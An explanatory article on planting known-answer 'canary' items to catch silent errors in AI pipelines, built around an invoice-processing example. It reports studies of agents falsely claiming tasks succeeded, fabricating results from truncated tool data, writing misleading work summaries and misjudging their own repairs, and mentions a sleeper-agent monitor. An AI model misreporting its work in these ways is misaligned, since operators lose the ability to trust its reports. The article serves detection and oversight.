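# Canary facts and known-answer checks for silent errors in multi-step AI pipelines

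## What is a canary fact, and what kind of error is it meant to catch?

A canary fact is an item with a known correct answer that the operators of an AI system plant among its real work. When the system gets the item wrong, the operators learn that something has broken, even if no program has crashed and the output sounds as confident as ever. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners once carried underground, which collapsed from carbon monoxide before the miners noticed any gas. The practice is older than today's AI models. Engineers test encryption software on inputs whose correct outputs they already know, and companies that pay people online to label pictures include some that an expert has already labelled.

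Canary facts are most useful in a pipeline, which is a sequence of steps, some done by AI models, in which each step works on the output of earlier ones. Some failures, such as a missing file, stop the program and produce an error message. A silent error is a wrong result that arrives in the normal format, with no crash, warning or expression of doubt. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents in online retail, defines it more strictly as a tool result that differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, yet is plausible, fits the expected format and carries no failure signal. (An agent is a model that chooses its own steps and calls software tools to carry them out.) In the paper's example, a user mostly watches videos of local football, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After a software update, the tool that summarises the user's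 interests returns "blockchain" instead of "local sports", and nothing stops later steps from using that label.

A silent error can also start outside the AI model. A defective processor can cause one, and so can an outside data service that returns a response that looks successful but does not answer the request, which *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls a silent API failure.

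A known-answer check compares a system's output with an answer set beforehand. The canaries are planted items that go through the pipeline like any others. Their correct answers make up the answer key, which must be stored where the pipeline cannot read it, because an agent with access to the key could copy from it.

"Canary fact" is not a settled term. Crowdsourcing projects use the term "gold questions", experimenters use "control items", and software teams use "golden sets" or "golden datasets". Langfuse, which makes tools for monitoring AI applications, defines a golden dataset as a curated collection of inputs with reviewed reference outputs. Teams often run such a set by itself before they release a change, whereas a canary fact is included in the live work. Some sources do use "canary" in roughly this sense. The monitor in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic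 Drift Analysis* (2025) adds two easy questions to each prompt, such as what the capital of France is, and flags replies that stray from earlier ones. The software consultancy WillowTree borrows the spies' term "canary trap" for facts that it plants to learn whether a model answers from the supplied documents or from memory. In *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), the canaries are deliberately bad items that should be rejected, such as a yield of 999,999%.

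Most other canaries in computing serve different purposes. A stack canary is a value that a compiler places in memory so that a program can detect an overflow. *Prompt Injection Canary Tokens* (Walker, 2026) describes random strings in a model's instructions that reveal a leak when they appear elsewhere, and *ContextLeak* (2025) applies the same idea to auditing private prompts. Benchmark creators put marker strings in their files so that developers can keep those files out of training data. A canary release, which C# Corner distinguishes from golden tests, gives a new software version to a few users first. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) uses canary tools to study how agents choose among tools.

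### An example with 2,000 invoices

Suppose a company's pipeline reads 2,000 supplier invoices. For each invoice, it extracts the total and the currency, converts the total to euros and matches the invoice to a supplier. It then sums the amounts by supplier and writes a report for the finance department.

The invoices come from several countries. An Irish supplier writes an amount in euros as "1,234.50", and a German supplier writes the same amount as "1.234,50", with a comma as the decimal mark. When an amount contains a point, the faulty extraction step treats the point as the decimal mark and drops the comma. It therefore reads "1.234,50" as 1.2345, or 1.23 euros after rounding. It reads a German invoice for "950,00" correctly because that amount has no point. The error affects only amounts of a thousand or more in the continental format.

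For example, a supplier might send ten invoices of 1,234.50 euros each, six from its Irish office and four from its German office. The table shows what happens to one German invoice during extraction, conversion and matching, and then to the supplier's total.

| Step | Correct result | Result with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extract total and currency | 1,234.50 EUR | 1.23 EUR |
| Convert to euros | 1,234.50 | 1.23 |
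| Match the supplier | right supplier | right supplier |
| Sum by supplier | 12,345.00 | 7,411.92 |
| Write the report | 12,345.00 | 7,411.92 |

Every step after the first correctly processes the number it receives. The report has the usual layout, the columns add up, and 7,411.92 euros is an ordinary amount to owe a supplier. A reader would suspect an error only if they remembered roughly what this supplier charges or went back to the scanned invoices.

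To catch the fault with a canary fact, the company adds an invoice from an invented supplier with the total "1.234,50" and records 1,234.50 euros in the answer key. When the report is ready, a few lines of ordinary code look up the invented supplier, find 1.23, and raise an alarm. This check doesn't depend on whether the rest of the report looks reasonable.

### How small error rates compound

Silent errors can start in more places in a longer pipeline. Suppose each of the five steps handles an invoice correctly 98% of the time. If an invoice comes out right only when all five steps do, the chance of that is 0.98^5, or about 90%. Around 190 of the 2,000 invoices are then wrong, even though each step has an error rate of only 2%. With 35 such steps, just under half of the invoices would be right.

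If each of *N* steps fails with probability *ε*, the chance of a correct final result is (1 − *ε*)^*N*. This formula assumes that the steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct if and only if every step is (derivation in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, 2026).

It is doubtful that the steps fail independently on invoices, since a blurred scan that causes an extraction error may well cause a supplier-match error too. Across the five steps, the share of invoices that come out right could range from 90% if failures never overlap to 98% if they always fall on the same invoices. The usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives 90.4% and is therefore rather pessimistic. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) avoids the assumption by multiplying conditional probabilities, such as the chance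 that the second step is right given that the first was. This gives the exact chance that all steps are right, but it requires measuring each step on inputs that are already correct. Independence is even less likely within a single model's output, because the model draws on its own earlier text as it writes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives this as a reason why the formula is too strict for language models, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a sequence.

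The other assumption is that no later step corrects an error. In a real pipeline, a later step might compare an invoice's total with the sum of its line items and repair the misread amount. Designers can also make the error rate of each step very low. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did so by splitting a task into the smallest possible pieces, so that a model could work on one at a time. Under the plain formula, an average of one failure per million steps would still leave only a 37% chance of finishing a million steps without an error. Whether errors compound therefore depends on how people build a pipeline, not on its length alone.

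Agents' measured accuracy fits the formula only loosely. In *Less Is More* (2026), an agent answering questions about program code took 4.8 steps on average. At 90% accuracy per step, it would have answered roughly 59% of questions correctly, but it answered only 25.0% correctly. Compounding alone would produce that score if accuracy per step were about 75%. The paper presents compounding as a hypothesis that fits the data but does not test it in isolation. It also reports other problems, such as agents that kept calling tools without converging on an answer.

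The decimal-comma fault affects every large amount in the continental format and no others, unlike a slip that has a 2% chance of occurring on any invoice. An average accuracy figure hides this kind of fault. If 40 of the 2,000 invoices have such amounts, the extraction step is still 98% accurate.

### How often current agents fail silently

One way to measure silent errors is to check what an agent reported at the end of tasks it failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent reports a task as complete but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an agent might tell a customer that an airline has processed a $686 refund when the airline's database has no record of one.

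Part of the evidence comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping, in which test programs inspect the database after the agent finishes. Advani used public records of runs by four models from around 2024, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Two of the four agent designs in those records could write either "success" or "fail" to a database when they stopped. Advani excluded the other two because they always wrote "success", which was useless as a self-assessment, and also excluded runs that ended without a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success".

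This figure is a share of failures, not of all runs, and it applies to two agent designs running old models. Advani's other dataset is more recent and covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents failed in 1,730 of these conversations and claimed success at the end of 616, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to infer in its written reasoning that an action must have worked, without checking. In airline and retail tasks, a little under half the failures were false successes, compared with 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani treats this last contrast with caution because there was only one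 such domain, with 15 cases, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if outside checks work.

Silent errors often begin before the end of a task, when a tool returns something wrong. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studies this with a testbed named RetryRealistic, which gives an agent real files, a database, a local web server and a restricted command line, then breaks one of them at a chosen moment. The study used 30 tasks and nine kinds of fault, such as a timeout, a denied permission or a result with some data missing. Four agents, running on two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with a fault assigned. They reached the correct answer in 45.6% of runs, ended in what the researchers class as honest failure in 37.1%, and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. This last share ranged from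 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smaller Llama.

The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a permission error blocked the data, 15% of runs ended in fabrication and 78% in honest failure. When the tool returned a truncated but plausible result, fabrication rose to 38%. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because it had received only half of the rows, which it added correctly. Kaynar and colleagues then kept the point of failure fixed and varied only the returned content. Misleading partial data produced fabrication in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for a plain statement that the data was unavailable. They call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts bad data as valid on first contact and builds on it. After a partial or malformed result, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

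The remedies tested in the same study show why a known answer can help. An instruction never to invent a value cut the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but not the rate for truncated data, which went from 38% to 40%. Adding a second model to supervise the agent, with code to check that the values in the agent's answer came from the tools' outputs, cut the overall rate to 10.8% but the rate for truncated data only to 32.1%. If the agent receives half the rows and sums them, the total does follow from the data it received, so a check needs information from outside that data, such as an answer key, to find the mistake.

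A third kind of evidence comes from code repair. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable records of complete runs. They looked for silent failures, meaning code that ran and passed the available functional checks but still had a security hole. Automatic scans flagged 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170. In 82 of these the agent had left out a required protection, in 52 the repair had introduced a new weakness, and in 36 an attacker could get around the defence. One agent, asked to fix a program that passed outside input to the system's command line, limited the input's length, renamed some variables and left the dangerous call in place.

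The figure of 170 out of 1,030, or 16.5%, is not an estimate of the failure rate for coding agents in general, because Bai and colleagues chose later batches of tasks to pursue failure patterns they had seen in earlier ones and used one inexpensive model throughout. More tellingly, several frameworks included a separate AI agent to review the work, and in the confirmed cases it rarely flagged the weakness. The frameworks also tended to fail in the same way. On 26 tasks, three or more of them left the same type of weakness, and those tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. Agreement between systems that share a model is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

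Larger and newer models do better but still miss most silent errors. Zhang and colleagues tested ten, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, giving each the same half-finished retail tasks with a correct value, a silently wrong value or a visible failure at the same point. The models completed 72–83% of tasks with the correct value, 51–56% with the visible failure and 28–40% with the silent error. They noticed 21–34% of the silent errors, even though calling the tool again would have returned the right value. They completed 31% of tasks after an early silent error and 40% after a late one, although only 13 of the 167 test cases had late errors. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so these figures don't measure how often silent errors arise.

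Records from working systems are scarcer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a single personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents, and about 70% of the silent failures were discovered because a person read the output and found it odd. In one incident, an error page got into the stored data, and a model turned it into a confident report about a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu wrote up only silent failures, so the study cannot show what share of all failures are silent.

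A silent error can also look like a normal empty result. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes a daily scan for a service that promotes academics' research. The scan scored a couple of dozen items, found none of them relevant and delivered nothing, as it would have in a week without good matches. But the pipeline had failed, and the logs were empty. A canary fact suits this case well because, if the scan had included one planted item that was certainly relevant, a result of zero would have revealed the failure.

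### Why a model's own confidence is weak evidence

A simpler alternative to planting items is to ask the model whether its work is correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. After one agent produced a repair, another agent running the same model inspected it and estimated the probability that it was correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but 35% of its repairs worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

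The estimates also barely separated good repairs from bad ones, which is a worse problem than constant overconfidence because subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it. A standard measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The three models scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. With only 100 tasks, these numbers are uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction, but none of them would let an operator sort reliable work from unreliable work. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered confidence by up to 15 percentage points. It raised the AUROC for two of the models, to 0.57 and 0.64, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it just lowered the scores of good and bad repairs alike.

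Models seem to have trouble catching their errors partly because they recognize the work as their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models fix an error in their own output with how well they fix the identical error when it comes from someone else, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" at the right place in the output often triggered a correction, which shows that the models had the ability to correct themselves. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a fresh session, and its survey of earlier research notes that models trying to correct themselves sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones.

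Using a different model as the judge does not solve the problem either. Advani gave records of agents' conversations to five judge models under several sets of instructions, and no combination reached an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. Giving the judges the full task specification made no real difference. They scored a conversation higher when the agent's closing message sounded as if the job was finished, whether or not it was. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, a simple statistical classifier trained on word patterns caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. However, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it needed labelled examples from the same line of business.

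Reviewers of this kind read an account of the work. In the invoice example, the account shows that the pipeline extracted 1.23 euros, converted it, matched it and added it up. These steps don't contradict each other, and a model that misread the invoice once may well make the same mistake when it rereads it. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists relying on a model's own report of its uncertainty as a common mistake, because the report sounds confident even when the content is invented.

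Newer models describe their own work more truthfully. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's technical report on those models, gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found its later Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. The false-success figures from older models therefore probably overstate how often the strongest current models misreport their work. But truthful reporting only helps with errors the model has noticed. It did not notice the decimal comma error, so even an accurate summary of the run would still list the invoice at 1.23 euros.

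## How is a canary fact chosen, placed and scored in an AI pipeline?

A canary fact provides a correct figure to check the output against, which the faulty invoice run lacks. Few researchers have tested planted items inside working AI pipelines, so most evidence on how to design canaries comes from benchmark building, data labeling and research on how models misread documents.

### Three ways to plant a known answer

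The invented invoice is mixed into the real batch as a complete document. It goes through the same steps as a real invoice, on the same day and with the same model version, settings and data feeds, so it can expose a fault in any of them. But it tests only how the pipeline handles the kind of document it imitates. An invoice in euros won't reveal a fault in the exchange rates, and a cleanly typed one won't reveal errors in reading blurred scans.

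A planted fact can also be smaller than an item. The operator places it in a document or other context that the pipeline reads, and later steps must carry it through to the output. Suppose the finance report also lists each supplier's payment terms, taken from contracts. The company could write a contract for an invented supplier that sets payment at 47 days after delivery, then look for that term in the report. This tests retrieval, summarising and the handoffs between steps, where accuracy can be lost. With the model and prompts held fixed, *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measured losses of up to 40.5 percentage points of accuracy at the interfaces between stages. It advises designers to tell any stage that lists quantities to keep the relationships between them. A good fact for this check therefore includes a relationship, since a step might keep the number 47 and lose the words "after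 delivery". The check misses errors elsewhere in the contract, because a summary can preserve the planted term and garble the rest.

Operators can also replay a fixed test set through the live system, as teams do with golden datasets. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes rerunning one set after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model or the surrounding logic. The team recorded the prompt, model, dataset version and configuration each time to compare results. Without known answers, people are poor judges of whether a change helped. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) had 20 people refine a prompt for labelling tweets with only the model's output to guide them. After four or more rounds, 9 of the 20 had improved the labelling accuracy.

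A replayed set of known cases misses problems peculiar to today's batch, such as a corrupted upload. It also becomes outdated as the real work changes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of content and estimate how often users see posts that break the rules. Before launch, the model's labels must come close enough to human labels on a set of known cases. After launch, the company retests the model on refreshed sets and sends a random share of each day's items to human reviewers to cover the live work that the sets leave out.

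### Designing the item

The operator starts designing a canary fact by deciding which error it should catch. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* describes a monitor that draws its planted questions from a pool of ten, including how many sides a triangle has. Such easy questions suit a monitor that looks for a hidden change in a model's behaviour, but in a pipeline that processes invoices, a model could answer all ten correctly and still misread every invoice written in German.

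Better candidates come from the pipeline's own history and from published lists of errors. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which describes a monitor for a working agent system, took six of its test cases from real incidents. For invoices, *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 10,656 receipts and analyses models' errors on it. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini 3 Pro often made up a plausible one. Models took "$" to mean US dollars without checking whether the seller's address was Canadian or Australian, and they swapped day and month in dates such as 02/03/24. They sometimes changed a line item's price to make the items add up to the total, an error that a check of the sum would miss. *OCR or Not?* (2026) gives examples of a model confusing an item's number with its quantity because the two fields were adjacent.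 In *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a model read a tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32.

Canaries are best at catching faults that affect every item of a certain kind. For example, *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) compared two extraction tools and found that unconventional date and currency formats were a main source of errors for one of them. A handful of canaries will usually miss an occasional misread digit, because it can happen on any invoice.

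The item must then contain what triggers the error. The faulty extraction step would have read an invoice for "950,00" correctly. A date of 13/03/24 is a weak test for swapped days and months because 13 can't be a month, and so is 05/05/24 because it reads the same either way. It also helps if the value occurs only once in the document. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) notes that repeated amounts on a receipt make it unclear which extracted value to compare with which.

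The next step is to set the expected answer, which must not come from the pipeline. If the company ran its invented invoice through the faulty pipeline and stored the result, the answer key would list the wrong value, 1.23, as correct. It is safer to write the answer first and create the document from it.

Letting a model write the test items is risky. In *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent drafted question-answer pairs about 100 Wikipedia excerpts, and people had to correct almost half of the pairs. Annotation and review took around 200 hours in total. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) reports a worse case, in which a length limit meant for one-letter replies also applied to a model writing test items in Turkish and cut its deliberately wrong answers down to a few words. The damaged items made one judge model look 32 points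 less accurate in Turkish than in English. The apparent gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and in a controlled experiment. Ballı found the fault only by reading the items.

Test items are easier to trust when code makes them by applying a fixed change to a known answer. Ballı had a script replace the first number in 30 of 50 sentences and deliberately skip the other 20. A simple comparison with the originals found all 20. Even carefully made answer keys contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues rejected any batch of human labels in which a sampled field was less than 97% accurate, and ended with an average accuracy of 98.7%. At that rate, about one stored answer in 77 is wrong, and each wrong answer can cause a false alarm, meaning a failed check when the pipeline is working normally.

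The model must also be unable to answer from memory. Woodruff and Freenor describe a question-answering system for a financial institution, built when GPT-4 was current, in *Detecting AI hallucination risk using a CIA technique*. The system scored surprisingly well in early tests, but some of its correct answers were not in the retrieved text. The team then halved the numbers in the client's documents and asked about them. An answer with the halved number had almost certainly come from the documents.

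A quick way to check whether a model already knows an answer is to ask the question with neutral filler in place of the document, as *Context or Knowledge* (2026) does, and see whether the model still gives the right value. Models differ in what they remember, so the paper repeats the check for each one, and an operator should repeat it after every change of model. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses invented people, organisations and places, and confirms that the model does no better than chance without the passage.

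Altered values have to stay consistent with one another. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for each document so that parts still summed to their total, dates stayed in order and lifespans remained plausible. If the total on an invoice changes, the line items and tax amount have to change too, or a competent pipeline may correctly flag the mismatch.

Invented values may also make a canary fail more often than a real item would. All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested reasoned less accurately about the invented versions of the documents, by up to 15.7% on one type of question, although the structure was identical. The wrong answers were rarely the remembered facts, so the unfamiliar content itself seems to have made the task harder. The difference in accuracy is probably smaller for invoices, because a model has not memorised the real suppliers' bills either.

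Some canaries should have "not found" as their right answer. In Wang and colleagues' error analysis, Gemini 3 Pro supplied 516 values that were not on the receipts. A set of canaries with every field filled would never reveal this error. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for extracting data from PDFs, distinguishes a field that the model explicitly marks as empty from one that it leaves out. A canary with no total should require the explicit mark, because a step that has failed silently also returns nothing. It should also be paired with a canary that has a total, because otherwise a pipeline that always answered "not found" would pass. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when training a model, so they gave only a modest reward for correct blanks to keep it from learning to leave everything blank.

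Otherwise, the canary should look like the real items. The easiest way to make a canary invoice is to copy a real one and change the supplier, invoice number and amounts. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of misleading texts, uses scripts to confirm that each altered text differs from its original only in the answer. *Context or Knowledge* keeps all versions of a document the same length.

It is harder to make a canary as difficult as the real work. To test AI judges, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) planted errors in answers, rated how subtle each one was, and tried up to three times to replace the obvious ones, but 431 of 2,092 (20.6%) remained too obvious. Removing them changed no result by more than 2.4 points. Still, a canary that is easier than the real work will generally pass too often.

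A canary built to trigger one fault can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole batch. That requires representative canaries, which fail about as often as the real items in the batch.

The answer key needs protection from people as well as from the pipeline. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn researchers to keep their known answers out of prompt examples and training data, because a leak inflates the score. A developer who pastes a failed canary into the prompt as an example can no longer use it to test the pipeline.

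Operators should also rotate the items so that a system can't come to recognise them. Each new version should change the surface details but keep what triggers the error. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for diagnosing the failures of AI agents, does something similar with "sibling tasks". If an agent computes a result from a spreadsheet but never saves it, its sibling task may use a database but also end with saving a file. Of 119 explained errors tested with sibling tasks, 48 did not recur in any of them. Either the explanation was wrong or the new setting had removed the trigger, so each new version of a canary needs its own test.

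Canaries should be scattered through the batch, because a fault that begins halfway through would not affect any placed at the start. Ordinary code must remove them before it computes the grand total or anyone makes a payment. Removing them is easy if each canary has its own invented supplier, since no real supplier's sum then includes it. The code should also count the canaries it removes, because a canary missing from the output is itself a failure.

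### Checking each step or only the end

An end-to-end check compares only the final output with the key, while a stage check does so after a single step. End-to-end checks take less work and test what the user will receive, including damage from handoffs that nobody thought to inspect, but they give little help in finding the cause. *Ekka* (2026) studied silent errors in the software that runs language models and found that 43.8% of the issues appeared as a drop in end-to-end accuracy, with a root cause that could lie anywhere in the system.

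A pipeline can also give a correct final answer even though an earlier stage went wrong. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) examined pipelines that retrieve documents and then answer questions from them. Of 551 runs with a fault in some stage, 202 (37%) still ended with a correct answer. Among those 202 runs, the coding agent Claude Code identified a faulty stage in 59 and another, Codex, in 32. A specialised method that examines the logs of every stage identified one in 144 runs. The study did not use planted answers, but it shows how many faults a check on final answers can miss.

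If the key holds an expected value for every step, code can locate a fault by checking the canary's value after extraction, after conversion and so on, and stopping at the first mismatch. That step received a correct input and produced a wrong output, so the fault is in the step or in something it relies on, such as a rate table. The comparison doesn't show whether later steps work, because their input was wrong. To test them, the operator can insert the correct value after the faulty step and run the remaining steps.

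Stage checks need more upkeep because redesigning a step may change the form of its output and cause false alarms. They can also fail when the final result is right, if a later step corrects the amount from the original invoice. Such a correction is unlikely when each step receives only the previous step's output. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tested pipelines of this kind with four models. A single fault at the first stage cut accuracy to between 23% and 67% of its fault-free level, depending on the model. An operator might therefore investigate when a stage check fails, but stop the report only if the end-to-end check fails too.

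### Deciding whether an answer matches

Scoring requires comparing the output with the answer key, because output in the right format can still be wrong. In one subject area that Ferguson and colleagues tested, 90% of the models' outputs were valid in form, but only 12.5% of the fields were right. They address this by attaching a comparison rule to each field.

An exact match accepts only the stored string. It suits invoice numbers and other codes, but it would raise a false alarm on "1234.50" when the key has "1,234.50". A normalised match first removes differences that should not matter, such as capital letters and spaces, but it can remove too much. If the code strips all points and commas, "1,234.50" and "12,345.0" both become 123450, and a tenfold error passes. Searching for the right answer inside a longer reply can also let errors through, because a key of "234.50" would match a reply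 containing "1,234.50". *Context or Knowledge* reduces the risk of an accidental match by also requiring that a specific wrong value be absent.

Some tools accept strings that differ by only a few characters. Ferguson and colleagues do this to tolerate typing errors, requiring a similarity of at least 0.8. This would be a bad rule for money. "7,234.50" differs from "1,234.50" in one of eight characters, so the similarity is 0.875 and the check would pass despite an error of 6,000 euros.

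It is better to convert amounts from strings to numbers before comparing them, and to allow a small difference. Ferguson and colleagues suggest 0.1%, which permits an error of 1.23 euros on an invoice for 1,234.50 euros but would miss the omission of a 400-euro invoice from a supplier's total of 500,000 euros. Where the arithmetic is fixed, as it is here, a tolerance of one cent is safer. Wang and colleagues allow a difference of less than a millionth, but they also treat zero and an empty field as equal. That is reasonable for a benchmark with inconsistent formats, but the invoice pipeline would then accept "0.00" for an invoice whose total is missing, and the finance department would conclude that the company owes nothing.

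Free text may need a model as grader, since a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Tighidet and colleagues tried an exact match first and sent only the mismatches to a model, whose verdicts agreed with human ones on all 200 examples they checked. This task is easier than the one Advani's judges failed at, because the grader is given the right answer and only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing. A grader can still be too lenient. Wang and colleagues instruct theirs to accept abbreviations such as "Co." for "Company", which is sensible for most names but risky when a canary tests whether the pipeline can tell two similar suppliers apart. Using a supplier number as the expected answer and requiring an exact match avoids this problem.

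The sleeper-agent monitor compares the meaning of a reply with that of four stored replies and flags the reply if even the closest match is too different. This allows for varied wording, but a wrong city may be close in meaning to the right one. Whatever the scoring rule, the operator should set it and the pass mark in advance. Fang and colleagues recommend basing the target on how the labels will be used, partly because a target chosen afterwards tends to shift towards the result the system achieved.

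### Testing the canary before use

A canary is a small piece of software and can have bugs. In Huang and colleagues' framework, a model builds test tasks for agents, each with an instruction, a working environment, a checker and a reference solution. Each task must pass three checks before use. First, the checker must accept the reference solution and reject an agent that does nothing. Second, the checker's code must be open to inspection. Third, a separate AI reviewer, which can read the task but not change it, looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

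Over 1,451 rounds of building, the run itself eliminated 349 candidates. The reviewer then rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102, or 58%, all of which had seemed to work. The most common problem, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. In 323 rounds the checker did not test the requested outcome, in 255 it enforced a requirement that the instruction never mentioned, and in 220 the instruction left out a rule that the agent needed. The environment gave away the solution in 51. (One round could have several of these problems.)

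The reviewer missed some defects too. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of the environments by hand and found one with a wrong expected value and five others with ambiguous format requirements, such as a checker that demanded exact spacing when the instruction had not specified any. The sample is small, but it suggests that a person should look at every canary. The reviewer ran on the same model as the builder, so the two may well have shared blind spots. *MisleadQA* screened its items more carefully, using two models from different companies, only one of which had not been used to construct them. Pairs of people then checked 150 of the final items, and both people in the pair approved 149.

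For an invoice canary, the same checks take a few minutes. The operator gives the comparison code a correct result, which must pass, and an empty one, which must fail. The operator should also test the result that the fault would produce, here 1.23, because a rule that rejects an empty report may still accept a wrong number. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* also disables each detector to confirm that the test depending on it fails, and keeps four legitimate outputs that the monitor must not flag.

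Shortcuts on an invoice are easy to overlook. If a payment slip repeats the total as "EUR 1234.50", the pipeline can get the right answer without reading the continental format. A filename like "canary_1234.50.pdf" also gives the answer away. A requirement is missing if the expected answer is in Canadian dollars but the pipeline's instructions don't say to use the address when a currency symbol is ambiguous. To catch damage like the kind that made the Turkish statistics misleading, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each source before computing anything.

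### Six canaries for the invoice pipeline

The table lists a small set of canary facts for the pipeline with 2,000 invoices. It assumes that one US dollar is worth 0.90 euros and one Canadian dollar 0.65. The answer key should take these rates from a different source than the pipeline does. Otherwise, an outdated rate would affect both the pipeline's result and the expected answer, and the check would miss the error. All the suppliers are invented but have ordinary-looking numbers in the supplier register.

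| Canary | Fault it targets | Extract | Convert (EUR) | Match | Sum and report (EUR) | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. German invoice, "1.234,50 EUR" | Point read as the decimal mark | 1,234.50 EUR | 1,234.50 | 4018 | 1,234.50 | 1.23 after extraction: all continental amounts of a thousand or more are suspect |
| B. Toronto address, "$2,460.00" | "$" read as US dollars | 2,460.00 CAD | 1,599.00 | 4133 | 1,599.00 | USD after extraction, then 2,214.00: other invoices with a bare "$" are suspect |
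| C. "USD 740.00" | Exchange rate inverted or out of date | 740.00 USD | 666.00 | 4207 | 666.00 | 822.22 after conversion: inverted rate. Another value: probably an old rate |
| D. Halvorsen Tools Ltd, "385.20 EUR"; the register also has Halvorsen Tooling Ltd | Similar suppliers confused | 385.20 EUR | 385.20 | 4071 | 385.20 | Another supplier number: real amounts may be under the wrong name |
| E. Second page missing, so no total | Total invented or guessed | not found | not found | 4352 | No amount; listed for a person to read | Any number: other incomplete invoices may have made-up totals |
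| F. Two invoices with different numbers, "310.00 EUR" each | Genuine invoice dropped as a duplicate | 310.00 EUR, twice | 310.00, twice | 4290, twice | 620.00 | 310.00 after summing: suppliers who bill the same amount repeatedly are suspect |

Canaries B and C both need a currency conversion, and an operator can learn more from the two results together than from either alone. If the pipeline reads "$" as US dollars, B fails after extraction and C passes. If it divides by the exchange rate when it should multiply, both pass extraction and fail at conversion, B with 3,784.62 euros and C with 822.22. Because each fault produces a different wrong number, the operator could often work out the cause from the final report alone. This is a good reason to choose the amounts carefully and calculate beforehand how each fault would change them.

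Canary E needs the explicit "not found" mark, for the reason given above. Its line items should be on the surviving page, because Wang and colleagues observed that models add up the items when a total is missing. Canary F breaks the rule about using each value only once, because the repeated amount triggers the fault. The stage checks therefore have to distinguish its two invoices by invoice number.

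All six canaries test the reporting step to some extent, because a model that writes the report could alter any of the figures. None of them tests dates, line-item prices or blurred scans. A company would need more canaries to cover those or to detect intermittent faults.

The set adds seven documents to the batch, for a total of 2,007. After the checks, the code removes the seven canary invoices and six suppliers and confirms that 2,000 invoices remain before computing the grand total. If it skipped the removal on a run where every canary passed, the report would overstate what the company owes by 4,504.70 euros.

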